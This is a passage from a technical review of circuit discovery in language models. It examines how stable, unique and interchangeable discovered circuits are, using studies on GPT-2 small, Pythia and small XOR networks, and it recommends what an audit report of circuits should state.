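None of these experiments repeated a count over a whole list of behaviours, so we can't tell from them how much a figure like 120 would change between runs. Even if the total barely changed, the circuits could be different. Suppose the auditor runs the search again with new prompts and finds 118 circuits, but only 70 of the original 120 have a match among them. The totals differ by less than 2%, yet 50 of the original circuits have no match in the second run.

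### Changing the wording

The high overlap for paraphrased prompts seems to conflict with another finding by Wu and colleagues. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts followed templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for different words, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]". The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. The researchers also found that circuits depended on the template in the other tasks they tried and in the smaller Pythia model.

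For one pair of prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", the circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of 0.13. When Wu and colleagues used the circuit from the senators prompt on the teachers prompt, the model favoured the wrong verb form.

The two studies are probably compatible. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing the edges, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. If the model uses one mechanism on half the prompts and another on the rest, averaging will produce a circuit that mixes the two. That circuit can stay much the same when every prompt is reworded, as long as the balance stays similar, even though it doesn't describe what the model does on any single prompt. The studies also used different tasks and circuit sizes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

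The number of circuits reported depends heavily on how an auditor groups the inputs. The agreement dataset has 15 templates, each with a singular and a plural version. An auditor who averages over everything will report one circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. One who separates singular from plural will report two, and one who lists every version of every template could report 30.

Wu and colleagues conclude that there may be no comprehensive circuit for a task, because people can phrase the same task in countless ways. In the conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, they call such a circuit "impossible" to find. In the full paper, their wording ranges from "may be challenging" to "infeasible". The mildest wording fits their evidence best, because they tested a limited set of templates and many of the circuits overlapped.

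They also found the problem in a model trained to use very few connections. On a coding task in which the model has to close a quotation, circuits for different templates had an average overlap of 0.31 in that model and 0.37 in a comparable ordinary one.

### When a circuit's score varies between prompts

The same circuit's faithfulness can vary widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent for some prompts on the John and Mary task. They were concerned that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

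Wu and colleagues argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless because they come from dividing by a very small number. The invented example below has two prompts, and its figures show how far the preference for the right answer moves when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one.

| | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 500% |
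| Total | 0.51 | 0.45 | 88% |

The circuit differs from the full model by 0.10 on prompt 1 and by only 0.04 on prompt 2, but the percentage for prompt 2 looks absurd because the full model barely responds to that prompt. Averaging the two percentages gives 290%, while dividing the totals gives 88%. Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the totals, as Wang and colleagues did.

That is a sensible way to score a circuit, but it makes prompts on which the circuit fails easier to overlook. The middle half of the scores that Miller and colleagues measured spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the variation wasn't confined to a few extreme cases. A report should give the spread as well as the total, especially if someone plans to rely on the circuit for individual prompts.

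### A stable core with unstable edges around it

Circuit figures may still carry information despite these results. The Jaccard index gives every edge the same weight, so a few important edges could appear in every run while many minor ones change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that accounted for importance might reveal a stable "functional core".

An average overlap can't show whether such a core exists. In the example with 30 strong edges and 100 weaker ones, two runs scored 0.52. They would score about the same if there were no core and each run picked 50 edges at random from the same 74. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how often each edge appears across runs.

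Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once and obtained 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small, then counted how often each edge appeared. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so there was some agreement about which edges matter. But no edge was in every circuit. The most frequent was in 91.5% of them, and only four of the edges they list were in more than 80%.

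One response is to build a consensus circuit from repeated runs. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the prompts, and keep only the edges that appear in a large enough share of the runs. On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, their circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary EAP-IG circuits with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges. Many edges in the ordinary circuits were therefore unnecessary for getting the right answer, which supports the idea of a core.

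The method also comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, the decision to keep an edge would be the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where each change adds, removes or replaces one prompt. If p is the probability of deleting a prompt and τ is the required share of runs, then

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the default settings in Anani and colleagues' experiments on image models, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Deleting 99% of the examples raises r to 59, but the dataset must be large enough for the search to work on the remaining 1%. The guarantee doesn't cover a different ablation method, or a new template that affects more than r prompts. Anani and colleagues also report that circuits converge on an "invariant core" when they repeat the search on different kinds of images, but they haven't shown this for language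 models.

Parekh builds a consensus over pruning thresholds instead of prompts, keeping only the edges that survive every combination of thresholds. The consensus circuit has about one-fortieth as many edges as the set that survive at least one combination. Parekh tested it by copying activations from a prompt with a different answer and measuring how far the output moved towards that answer. The components in the consensus circuit had 57% of the effect of the full set, compared with 20% for the same number of random components. This is a good result for such a small circuit, but the consensus excludes edges that survived most combinations but not all, and in one analysis these carried 45% of the total influence.

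A strict consensus can also remove something the model always uses. Suppose two edges do the same job, and each run of the search picks one or the other. Each edge appears in half the runs, so the consensus drops both, even though every run found one of them. This could easily happen in networks with backup components, such as the heads that take over from the name movers in GPT-2 small. If different templates use different circuits, a consensus across templates may contain almost nothing.

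Consensus circuits are most useful for finding which parts of an explanation are safe to rely on. They are less useful for counting, because the method is designed to return one circuit per behaviour and doesn't show how many others would have passed.

### The minimum a report should state

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the average overlap and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap runs. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the lowest average overlap for calling a circuit stable. In their bootstrap experiments, only the one-edge circuits reached it. The exact threshold matters less than publishing the overlap and how the results change with the main settings.

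For the invented audit, a sufficient statement could look like this:

| Item | What the auditor would state |
|---|---|
| Components | Attention heads and MLP layers, without separating positions in the prompt |
| Ablation | Edges outside the circuit take their values from a matching corrupted prompt |
| Discovery method | EAP-IG with five steps, averaging scores over all prompts for a behaviour |
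| Cut-offs | At most 2% of edges, and at least 80% faithfulness, dividing totals |
| Prompts | 200 per behaviour, from five templates, with the full list attached |
| Merging rule | Circuits form one group if every pair has a Jaccard index of at least 0.5 |
| Repeat runs | 104 to 133 circuits in 100 bootstrap runs, with an average overlap of 0.62 for each behaviour |
| Other settings | 71 circuits with a 90% pass mark, 126 with CEAP, and 210 with a separate search for each template |

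This information shows that a count of 130 next year would be within chance variation, and that the pass mark and the treatment of templates affect the count far more than the choice between EAP-IG and CEAP does.

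## Finding out how many other circuits would have passed the same test

Repeating a search shows how much its results vary, but not how many other circuits would have passed the same test. A search ends when it finds a circuit that passes, so the auditor's report looks the same whether that circuit was the only one or one of thousands. To find out how many others would pass, researchers can test every possible circuit in a small enough network, or run a search designed to find alternatives.

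### Every circuit in a tiny network

The XOR network in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* is small enough for the first approach. XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two middle layers of three neurons each, and one output, which makes 18 connections (6 + 9 + 3). Each connection can be kept or removed, which gives 2^18 = 262,144 possible circuits. The researchers ran each circuit on its own, and 85 got every answer right.

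The test was fairly strict, since only 85 circuits passed it, about 0.03% of the possible subsets. But a search that returned one of these circuits would not have revealed the other 84.

The researchers then worked out what the neurons in each passing circuit could be computing. They allowed only logic gates, so they had to divide each neuron's activations into a low range, labelled 0, and a high range, labelled 1. Often there was more than one place to divide them. Here is a neuron from another XOR network of the same shape:

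| Inputs | Activation | Label if the cut-off is −0.003 | Label if the cut-off is 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 1 | Lowest | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| Both are 0 | Highest | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting gate | | "Not both" | "Neither" |

Later neurons can also be labeled in more than one way, and the numbers of options multiply. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels each, or 45,543 in total.

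Some of these labellings conflict less than you might expect from the total. When a neuron has three levels of activation, its level roughly tracks how many inputs are 1, and "not both" and "neither" are two crude ways to reduce that count to a single 0 or 1. A three-valued label would have covered both. But the method missed any gate that the network spreads over several neurons, so the true number of labellings could also be higher.

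The paper's second counting method starts from an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both". The researchers test whether a neuron holds one of the algorithm's intermediate results by running the network on one input, copying in the neuron's activation from another input, and checking that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. They tried two algorithms on the first network and found 159 placements of intermediate results that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

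The second network gave very different numbers:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with perfect accuracy | 85 | 59 |
| Ways of labelling them | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Placements of algorithms | 159, from 2 algorithms | 12, from 56 algorithms |

Both networks have the same shape and compute the same function. The first has more circuits and the second has more labellings, so which one has more explanations depends on which of these we count. When the researchers repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes, no network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

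### Padding

Parts that do nothing can also raise a circuit count. Suppose eight connections are enough to compute XOR, and five others never affect the answer. Each of the five can be included or left out, so 2^5 = 32 circuits pass the test, all with the same eight working connections. With ten idle connections, 1,024 circuits would pass.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* requires each placement of an algorithm to be minimal, but not each circuit. A circuit only needs perfect accuracy and a path from an input to an output. It can therefore contain idle connections, and including or leaving out up to five of them gives up to 32 versions of the same working circuit. As few as three working circuits could account for all 85 that were counted. The 85 could also be different mechanisms, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

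Padding might also explain why the counts rose with network width and fell as networks learned more tasks. A wider network probably has more idle parts, and a network that has learned more tasks probably has fewer. If so, the counts would partly measure the network's spare capacity, not just the number of ways it computes XOR.

These counts, which reached a median of 910,000 in the widest networks, are also lower bounds. There were too many circuits to test them all, so the researchers tested only those that left out more than 30% of the network's components. The untested circuits are the largest and can include the most unnecessary components, so testing them would raise the count without necessarily revealing anything new.

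The same caution applies to the paper's largest network, which distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s and has 784 inputs. The researchers split it in two, searched only the last four layers, which contain ten neurons, and found 3,209 circuits that passed. Joining any of these to the whole first part gives a passing circuit for the full network. The full network therefore has at least 3,209 passing circuits, but the ones counted here differ only in the last four layers.

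The remedy for padding is to count only minimal circuits, meaning those in which no smaller part would pass. Suppose a pool has 12 neurons, and a subset passes if it contains both neurons 1 and 2, or both neurons 3 and 4. Of the 4,096 subsets, 1,792 pass, but only two are minimal.

Removing one part at a time isn't enough to check this, because two parts might cancel each other out, so that removing either one spoils the answer but removing both does no harm. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) started with the one-at-a-time check and later replaced it with a test of every smaller subset.

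### Looking for alternatives in GPT-2 small

Nobody can test all 2^32,491 subsets of the edges in GPT-2 small. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead changed the search so that it avoids circuits it has already found. Their method gives every edge a score that determines how likely the search is to keep it, and adjusts all the scores together to reduce a total penalty:

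total penalty = errors on the task + size of the circuit + success of the edges left out + overlap with earlier circuits

The researchers choose how much weight each term gets. The third term favours circuits the model needs. Edges outside the circuit contribute zero, so the circuit has to work alone. Chen and colleagues call such a circuit a sheaf.

On the John and Mary task, Chen and colleagues found two circuits that both chose the right name every time. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.041. The researchers describe this overlap as close to chance. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice chance, though still very low.

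They repeated this on eight other tasks, mostly grammatical ones such as choosing between "herself" and "himself". The two circuits for each task overlapped by 0.05 to 0.11, and every circuit was right on more than 90% of prompts. When the researchers removed the overlap term and changed only the random starting point, the overlap rose to between 0.19 and 0.26 across the nine tasks. An auditor who only repeats a search will therefore underestimate how different passing circuits can be.

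The overlap between two circuits also depends on whether we count nodes or edges. The two John and Mary circuits shared 64% of their combined nodes but only 4% of their edges. The node overlap isn't strong evidence that they are one circuit with different wiring, because each circuit used about 70% of all the nodes, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

### Whether the alternatives are independent

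Chen and colleagues conclude that several circuits can each support the task on their own. Their results support this, but don't show that one circuit could take over if another were removed.

When the first circuit's 1,158 edges were removed from the model and all others were kept, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The remaining edges included 1,193 of the 1,289 in the second circuit, which had got every answer right by itself. Either the 96 edges that the two circuits share are essential, or the edges outside both circuits interfere. The search also made this result more likely, because it penalised circuits that the model could do without.

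Chen and colleagues found further evidence that the shared edges matter when they ran the search 20 times with the overlap penalty. The resulting circuits had 929 edges on average and used 7,382 different edges between them, but 11 edges appeared in all 20, even though the search was penalised for reusing them. If each run had chosen its edges at random, we would expect no edge to appear in every run. With only those 11 edges switched on, the model gave the right name more than 90% of the time.

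Padding is therefore a concern here too. If 11 edges account for most of a circuit's performance, two circuits could each contain those 11 plus a different set of about 900 that contribute little. Their overlap would be close to zero even though they relied on the same mechanism. The penalty on size discourages useless edges but evidently doesn't remove them all.

Within the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found three that gave the right answer on 86.7% of prompts by themselves. They form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer to the value input of one attention head, and from there to the output. This is strange because Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one that normally lowers the score of the right name. Without its query and key inputs, the head may be unable to attend selectively and so average over the whole sentence. It would then lower the score of the repeated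 name twice and that of the other name only once. If so, the three edges pass the test because of a side effect of removing those inputs, and their success is weak evidence about how the full model does the task.

These three edges seem to be necessary only for a circuit that has to handle both forms of the prompt. In one form, the giver is the first of the two people named at the start of the sentence, and in the other the giver is the second. When Chen and colleagues banned the three edges and searched using both forms together, they found no circuit that was right more than 80% of the time. When they ran a separate search for each form, they found small circuits that worked well without any of the three edges.

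One of their results needs an independent check. Cutting any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. In a simple chain, cutting one edge already stops the flow, so it isn't clear why cutting a second should matter so much.

They also ran the 20 searches on Pythia-160M, another small language model, and again found few edges common to every run. But these circuits were larger and less accurate, getting about 80% of the John and Mary prompts right.

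### Why many circuits could give the same answer

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that such alternatives should exist:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores, so a circuit's effect is the sum of the effects of its edges.
2. Divide the range of possible sums into small boxes.
3. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box and give nearly the same scores. If there are far more, some pair in the same box will share few edges.
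4. If the right answer leads by a large enough margin, the small difference in scores doesn't change the answer.

For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 edges out of 20. If each edge changes the score by at most 1 in either direction, and the changes add up, every circuit's total change lies between −10 and 10. About 200 intervals of width 0.1 cover that range, so at least one interval contains over 900 circuits. Their scores differ by at most 0.1, which won't matter if the right name leads by 3.5.

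The argument weakens quickly as the number of prompts grows, because two circuits have to match on every prompt. With 200 boxes per prompt, two prompts need 40,000 boxes and three need 8 million. The proof uses a simplified graph with one removable edge for each attention head and MLP layer, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and about 10^47 subsets. After about 20 prompts, there are more boxes than subsets and the guarantee no longer holds. The graph in the experiments is more detailed and has far more subsets, but its circuits also contain many more edges, so their sums can cover a wider range.

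Two circuits in the same box agree with each other, but both could disagree with the full model. The box argument doesn't rule this out, so Chen and colleagues also have to assume that the circuits agree with the full model. The proof plausibly explains how alternative circuits arise, but the evidence that they exist in language models comes from the experiments.

### Every subset of 14 attention heads

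A third option is to test every subset of a small pool of a language model's components. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the John and Mary task. It took the 14 attention heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. It did this for GPT-2 small and for five models of the same design that differed from each other only in their random starting point.

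He and colleagues replaced the outputs of the chosen heads, at the last position in the prompt, with those heads' outputs on a twin prompt that has the other answer. They left the rest of the model running, which a faithfulness test does not do. A subset of heads passed if the model switched to the twin's answer more than 90% of the time. This test identifies heads that carry the answer at the end of the process, but not the earlier steps that work it out.

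The smallest passing set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the five retrained models. In every model, it was the only set of its size in the pool that passed. For each retrained model, the researchers also tested all 10,296 possible pairs of its 144 heads, and only one pair passed.

This is good evidence that a language model doesn't always contain many equally good circuits for the same question. If the question is specific enough and the rule is to choose the smallest set that passes, there can be exactly one answer. That uniqueness depends on the rule, because larger sets also passed.

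The size of the smallest set still depends on the threshold. At 95% instead of 90%, some of the five retrained models needed two heads and others needed three. In one of them, the number went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy on the task stayed above 97%. This happened because the best pair's success rate fell below the threshold and then rose above it again. An auditor who tracked only the number of heads might have reported that the mechanism had changed.

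### Every subset of 12 neurons

In two studies, Yavuz took groups of 12 neurons and tested every subset of each group. The paper is a single-author preprint with at most 11 usable questions per model, and the models had no more than 1.7 billion parameters, so its numbers are rough estimates.

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Each question had between 15 and 306 minimal subsets of the selected neurons with at least half the effect of all 12. For eight of the ten questions, at least two of these subsets had no neurons in common.

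Those numbers sound like evidence of many rival mechanisms, but the neurons' effects almost perfectly added up, and addition alone can produce numbers like these. Suppose 12 neurons have equal effects that simply add:

| Share of the total effect needed to pass | Neurons needed | Minimal subsets | Can two of them be completely separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 | 495 | Yes |
| 50% | 6 | 924 | Yes |
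| 70% | 9 | 220 | No |

The only mechanism here is a sum of 12 small contributions, yet the number of circuits that pass the test ranges from 220 to 924. Whether separate subsets exist depends only on the pass mark.

The neurons in the first study also carried no detectable information about the particular question. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the model's preference hardly changed. The model relies on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, so setting it to zero does damage regardless of the question.

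The second study used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*?" The model has to identify the main character, Simba, and then his father's killer, Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone, where the answer is "Simba", into a run on the full question. This made the model rank the intermediate answer above the final one in most cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did.

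| Model | Questions on which the 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions with two separate subsets that each did so |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Changing the answer rarely required the whole group. The smallest subset that changed it had one to eight neurons. For the *Lion King* question, that subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

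Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. Yavuz measured confidence as the right answer's logit minus the intermediate answer's. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases where this difference was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was 4 or more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen and presents the link as exploratory.

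The link makes sense, though. If effects added up, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer only if the whole group had at least twice the effect needed. That is more likely when the lead is small, because less effect is needed. So the number of alternatives may reflect how close the model was to changing its answer as much as how its neurons are organised.

There is further reason for caution because Yavuz identified the separate subsets from the scores of two possible answers, without checking what the model would write. Yavuz did check this for four subsets, on the *Lion King* question in Qwen, but all four shared the same two neurons. Copying activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. Yavuz would have missed any alternatives outside the 12 chosen neurons.

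### How many experiments a claim needs

Testing every subset on every relevant prompt is impossible for a commercial model, so an auditor has to rely on samples. He and colleagues worked out what samples can establish. The claim "at most three heads are enough" needs only one set of heads that works. The minimum average number of interventions needed to establish it is

ln(1/α) / D

where α is the accepted risk of making a false claim, and D is the average amount of evidence from one intervention. For a set of heads with a success rate of p and a threshold of t,

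D = p × ln(p/t) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − t))

If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough. With a threshold of 90% and an accepted risk of 5%, the formula gives:

| True success rate | Minimum interventions |
|---|---|
| 95% | about 180 |
| 92% | about 1,260 |
| 91% | about 5,230 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the cost. In practice, their tests of circuits needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

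Researchers more often measure the success rate on a fixed batch of prompts and report whether it is above the threshold. He and colleagues tested this method on cases where the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold. It wrongly accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. One reason is that when many sets are tested on the same prompts, each has a chance to pass by luck. Their own procedure, which keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough, accepted no false claims in 3,600 trials on language models.

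They then applied it to seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before running the experiments, they wrote down 223 claims of the form "at most this many heads are enough" and the number of interventions they expected to need for each. They established 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more tests, because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. The researchers established the exact size of the smallest set in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For naming a country's capital, the smallest set had two heads in one Qwen model and three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family, although all three models answered correctly at least 99.9% of the time.

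None of these claims implies that the set is unique. To establish that only one set of three heads works in GPT-2 small, a researcher would have to rule out the other 487,343 sets. An auditor therefore needs much more evidence to write "we found *the* circuit" than to write "we found a circuit that passes."

### Whether stricter tests leave fewer circuits

One could object that so many circuits pass only because the tests are too easy. Some of the evidence supports this.

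The usual test on the John and Mary task requires only that the circuit give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. A stricter test requires it to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues tried both with an existing method called Edge Pruning. The two most different circuits from repeated runs had an overlap of 0.06 under the easier test and 0.34 under the stricter one. On a task of completing a Python function's documentation, the overlap rose from 0.11 to 0.34.

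Chen and colleagues regard this stability as only apparent, but it could also mean that the stricter test excludes more alternatives. The experiment can't settle this because nobody deliberately looked for alternatives that pass the stricter test. The researchers couldn't add a penalty for overlap to Edge Pruning, so they used ordinary repeat runs.

A wider range of prompts can also make a test stricter. Circuits could pass without the three-edge core when they had to handle only one form of the John and Mary sentence, but not when they had to handle both. This suggests that auditors who want fewer alternatives should define behaviours broadly. But a circuit for a broad behaviour may combine several mechanisms and describe none of them well, as with the subject-verb agreement templates.

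Choosing the smallest circuit worked for He and colleagues, but which circuit is smallest depends on the pass mark. On the John and Mary task, three edges are enough for a pass mark of 85% accuracy, but not for 90%. Small circuits may also be more likely to pass by a trick, because they leave out most of what the model normally does.

Changing how a network learns has had mixed results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of passing circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of ways to label them from 107,000 to 285,000. Training the networks for longer, until they made smaller errors, did not reduce the number of circuits.

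Training a model to use very few connections might also reduce the number of circuits that pass, because the model has fewer possible circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher tested a sparse model, but they compared circuits for different templates and did not look for alternatives within a single template, so their results don't settle this. A better test would be to run Chen and colleagues' search for alternatives on a sparse model and an ordinary one that perform equally well.

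In the invented audit, the auditor can't count every alternative circuit, but they could check a random sample of 30 of the 360 explained behaviours. For each one, they could run ten more searches, penalising overlap with every circuit already found. Before comparing two circuits, they should remove as many unnecessary edges as they can, because these edges could make two versions of the same circuit look different.

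Suppose that 24 of the 30 behaviours have another circuit that meets the 80% pass mark and shares few edges with the first. The auditor could then estimate that 80% of the explained behaviours have such an alternative, give or take about 14 percentage points. For the other six, the auditor could say only that ten searches had found no alternative.

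## Testing whether circuits that look different do different things

Two circuits for the same behaviour that share few edges could represent two mechanisms or be incomplete maps of the same one. Comparing their edges can't settle which. Researchers can learn more from a transfer test, in which they run each circuit on the prompts used to find the other.

### How a transfer test changes the count

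Suppose researchers have found three circuits, X, Y and Z, each from its own set of prompts. They run each circuit on all three sets and get these invented faithfulness scores:

| | X's prompts | Y's prompts | Z's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit X | 90% | 87% | 22% |
| Circuit Y | 88% | 91% | 18% |
| Circuit Z | 25% | 20% | 92% |

Of the three structures here, X and Y can replace each other almost perfectly. If the researchers merge circuits that are this interchangeable, the count falls to two. Testing each of the 120 circuits in the invented audit in place of every other would take 120 × 119 = 14,280 tests. Each test only involves running a circuit, which takes much less compute than finding one.

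A larger circuit will generally pass more transfer tests than a smaller one, and the complete network would pass all of them, so the comparison is fairest between circuits of similar size.

A circuit can also pass a test for reasons its discoverers didn't expect. Wang and colleagues described their John and Mary circuit as one that detects the repeated name and suppresses it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes prompts on which this mechanism should fail. In one, extra sentences bring the mentions of Mary to three, and then John, named only once before, gives someone a drink. Suppressing the most repeated name would leave "John", the wrong answer. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuit still worked on such variants and needed only some additional input edges, although mean ablation can inflate its score. Wang and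 colleagues had apparently found the right components but described their function incompletely.

### Rare words and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used transfer tests to check whether language models copy rare and common words with different circuits. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target word next.

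The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text. Words in the middle of the lowest band occur about twice per million tokens, and words in the middle of the highest band occur about 100 times. A control condition mixed all four bands in their natural proportions. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and repeated each condition three times with new words. This produced 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 runs).

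A comparison of edges alone might have suggested that larger models develop separate circuits for rare and common words. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.01 to 0.03 on the Jaccard index. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger. Of all the edges found in the smallest model, 66% appeared under all five conditions, compared with 15% in the largest.

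To test this, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added those found for just one condition. They measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other four divided by the gain on the condition the added edges came from.

| Model | Gain on own condition | Average gain on the others | Transfer efficiency |
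|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 12.2 points | 9.9 points | 81% |
| 160M | 30.4 points | 28.2 points | 93% |
| 410M | 45.0 points | 43.4 points | 96% |
| 1B | 51.3 points | 48.5 points | 94% |
| 1.4B | 75.6 points | 73.3 points | 97% |

Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. So the edges found only for rare words did improve accuracy, but they helped almost as much with common words. Edges specific to one condition were also unstable, with only about 1% appearing in all three of that condition's runs, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to every condition. The Darmstadt team calls this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

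The edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of a full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Edges found under at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear under all five conditions probably lowers accuracy because it excludes routes that can substitute for one another.

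A majority vote over conditions produces one circuit that works for all of them, but that circuit is about as large as the ones it replaces. When the team repeated the experiment on subject-verb agreement, the majority cores had 28 to 367 edges, depending on the model, while the circuits they replaced averaged 30 to 386.

The researchers also copied activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

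In the largest model, however, circuits found on rarer words got 92% of prompts with more common words right, while circuits found on more common words got only 72% of prompts with rarer words right. The averages over all conditions hide this asymmetry, because circuits scored 88% on their own condition and 86% on the others. The team attributes the asymmetry to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the other circuits. That is plausible, because the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models in the agreement task, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

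### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The Darmstadt team measured these scores at edge level, keeping only the connections ACDC had selected. Many researchers instead use source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected at least one of them. If a head sends its output to 200 later components and the search selected three of those connections, an edge-level test keeps three and a source-level test keeps all 200.

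Switching from edge level to source level raised the accuracy of the core common to all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 points in the largest, from about 12% to about 97%. An auditor with a pass mark of 80% would reject the largest model's core at edge level and accept it at source level.

The 85 points shouldn't be subtracted from other published scores. They come from a deliberately incomplete circuit, whereas the full circuits in that model already averaged 88% at edge level, so their average could rise by at most 12 points. But the result does show how poor a circuit can be and still pass at source level.

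Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. If two circuits use different edges from the same components, a source-level test keeps the same connections for both, so they get the same score.

### A task with two known mechanisms

The circuits for rare and common words appeared interchangeable in the test, but a test that could never detect a difference would have given the same result. The Darmstadt team therefore built a positive control, a task that they knew involved two mechanisms. Each prompt begins with a cue. Under one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy whatever followed it. Under the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt's context and answer from a table it memorised during training. Prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different right answers.

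The researchers trained ten small transformers, and seven learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, they checked whether the rules relied on different parts of the network. Removing the attention heads from the last three of the four layers had to damage copying but not the memorised answers. Removing the MLPs from the same layers had to damage the memorised answers but not copying. Six models passed both tests.

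They then used the same procedure as in the main experiment. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 from run to run and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. A circuit for one rule was right 58% of the time on prompts for the other, where guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other. Their transfer efficiency was −6%, compared with 81% or more for the frequency bands.

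So the procedure can detect two mechanisms when they are clearly separate. But this was an easy case, because one rule depended on attention heads and the other on MLPs, and the researchers excluded the model in which the separation wasn't clean. The control doesn't show that the test would distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their components, as mechanisms in a commercial language model might.

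### Differences the test could have missed

The main experiment could have missed small differences. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a circuit's advantage on its own condition had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

The added edges helped their own condition slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 points, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. The team considers it a side effect of patching in activations from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, the circuits in the three largest models got almost nothing right, so an advantage would have been hard to detect. With average activations, the added edges in the largest model raised accuracy by 14 points on their own condition and 9 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 66%. That difference wasn't statistically significant,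 but it leaves open the possibility that a small part of the circuit is specialised.

The test was also too coarse to detect some kinds of specialisation. ACDC made one decision about each edge for the whole prompt. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, a circuit transferred from one to the other would include that edge at both positions and pass the test. Two features inside one MLP layer would be just as hard to tell apart. The circuits transferred even though some processing did depend on frequency. The models settled on their answer 78–90% of the way through their layers for rare words and 61–72% for common ones.

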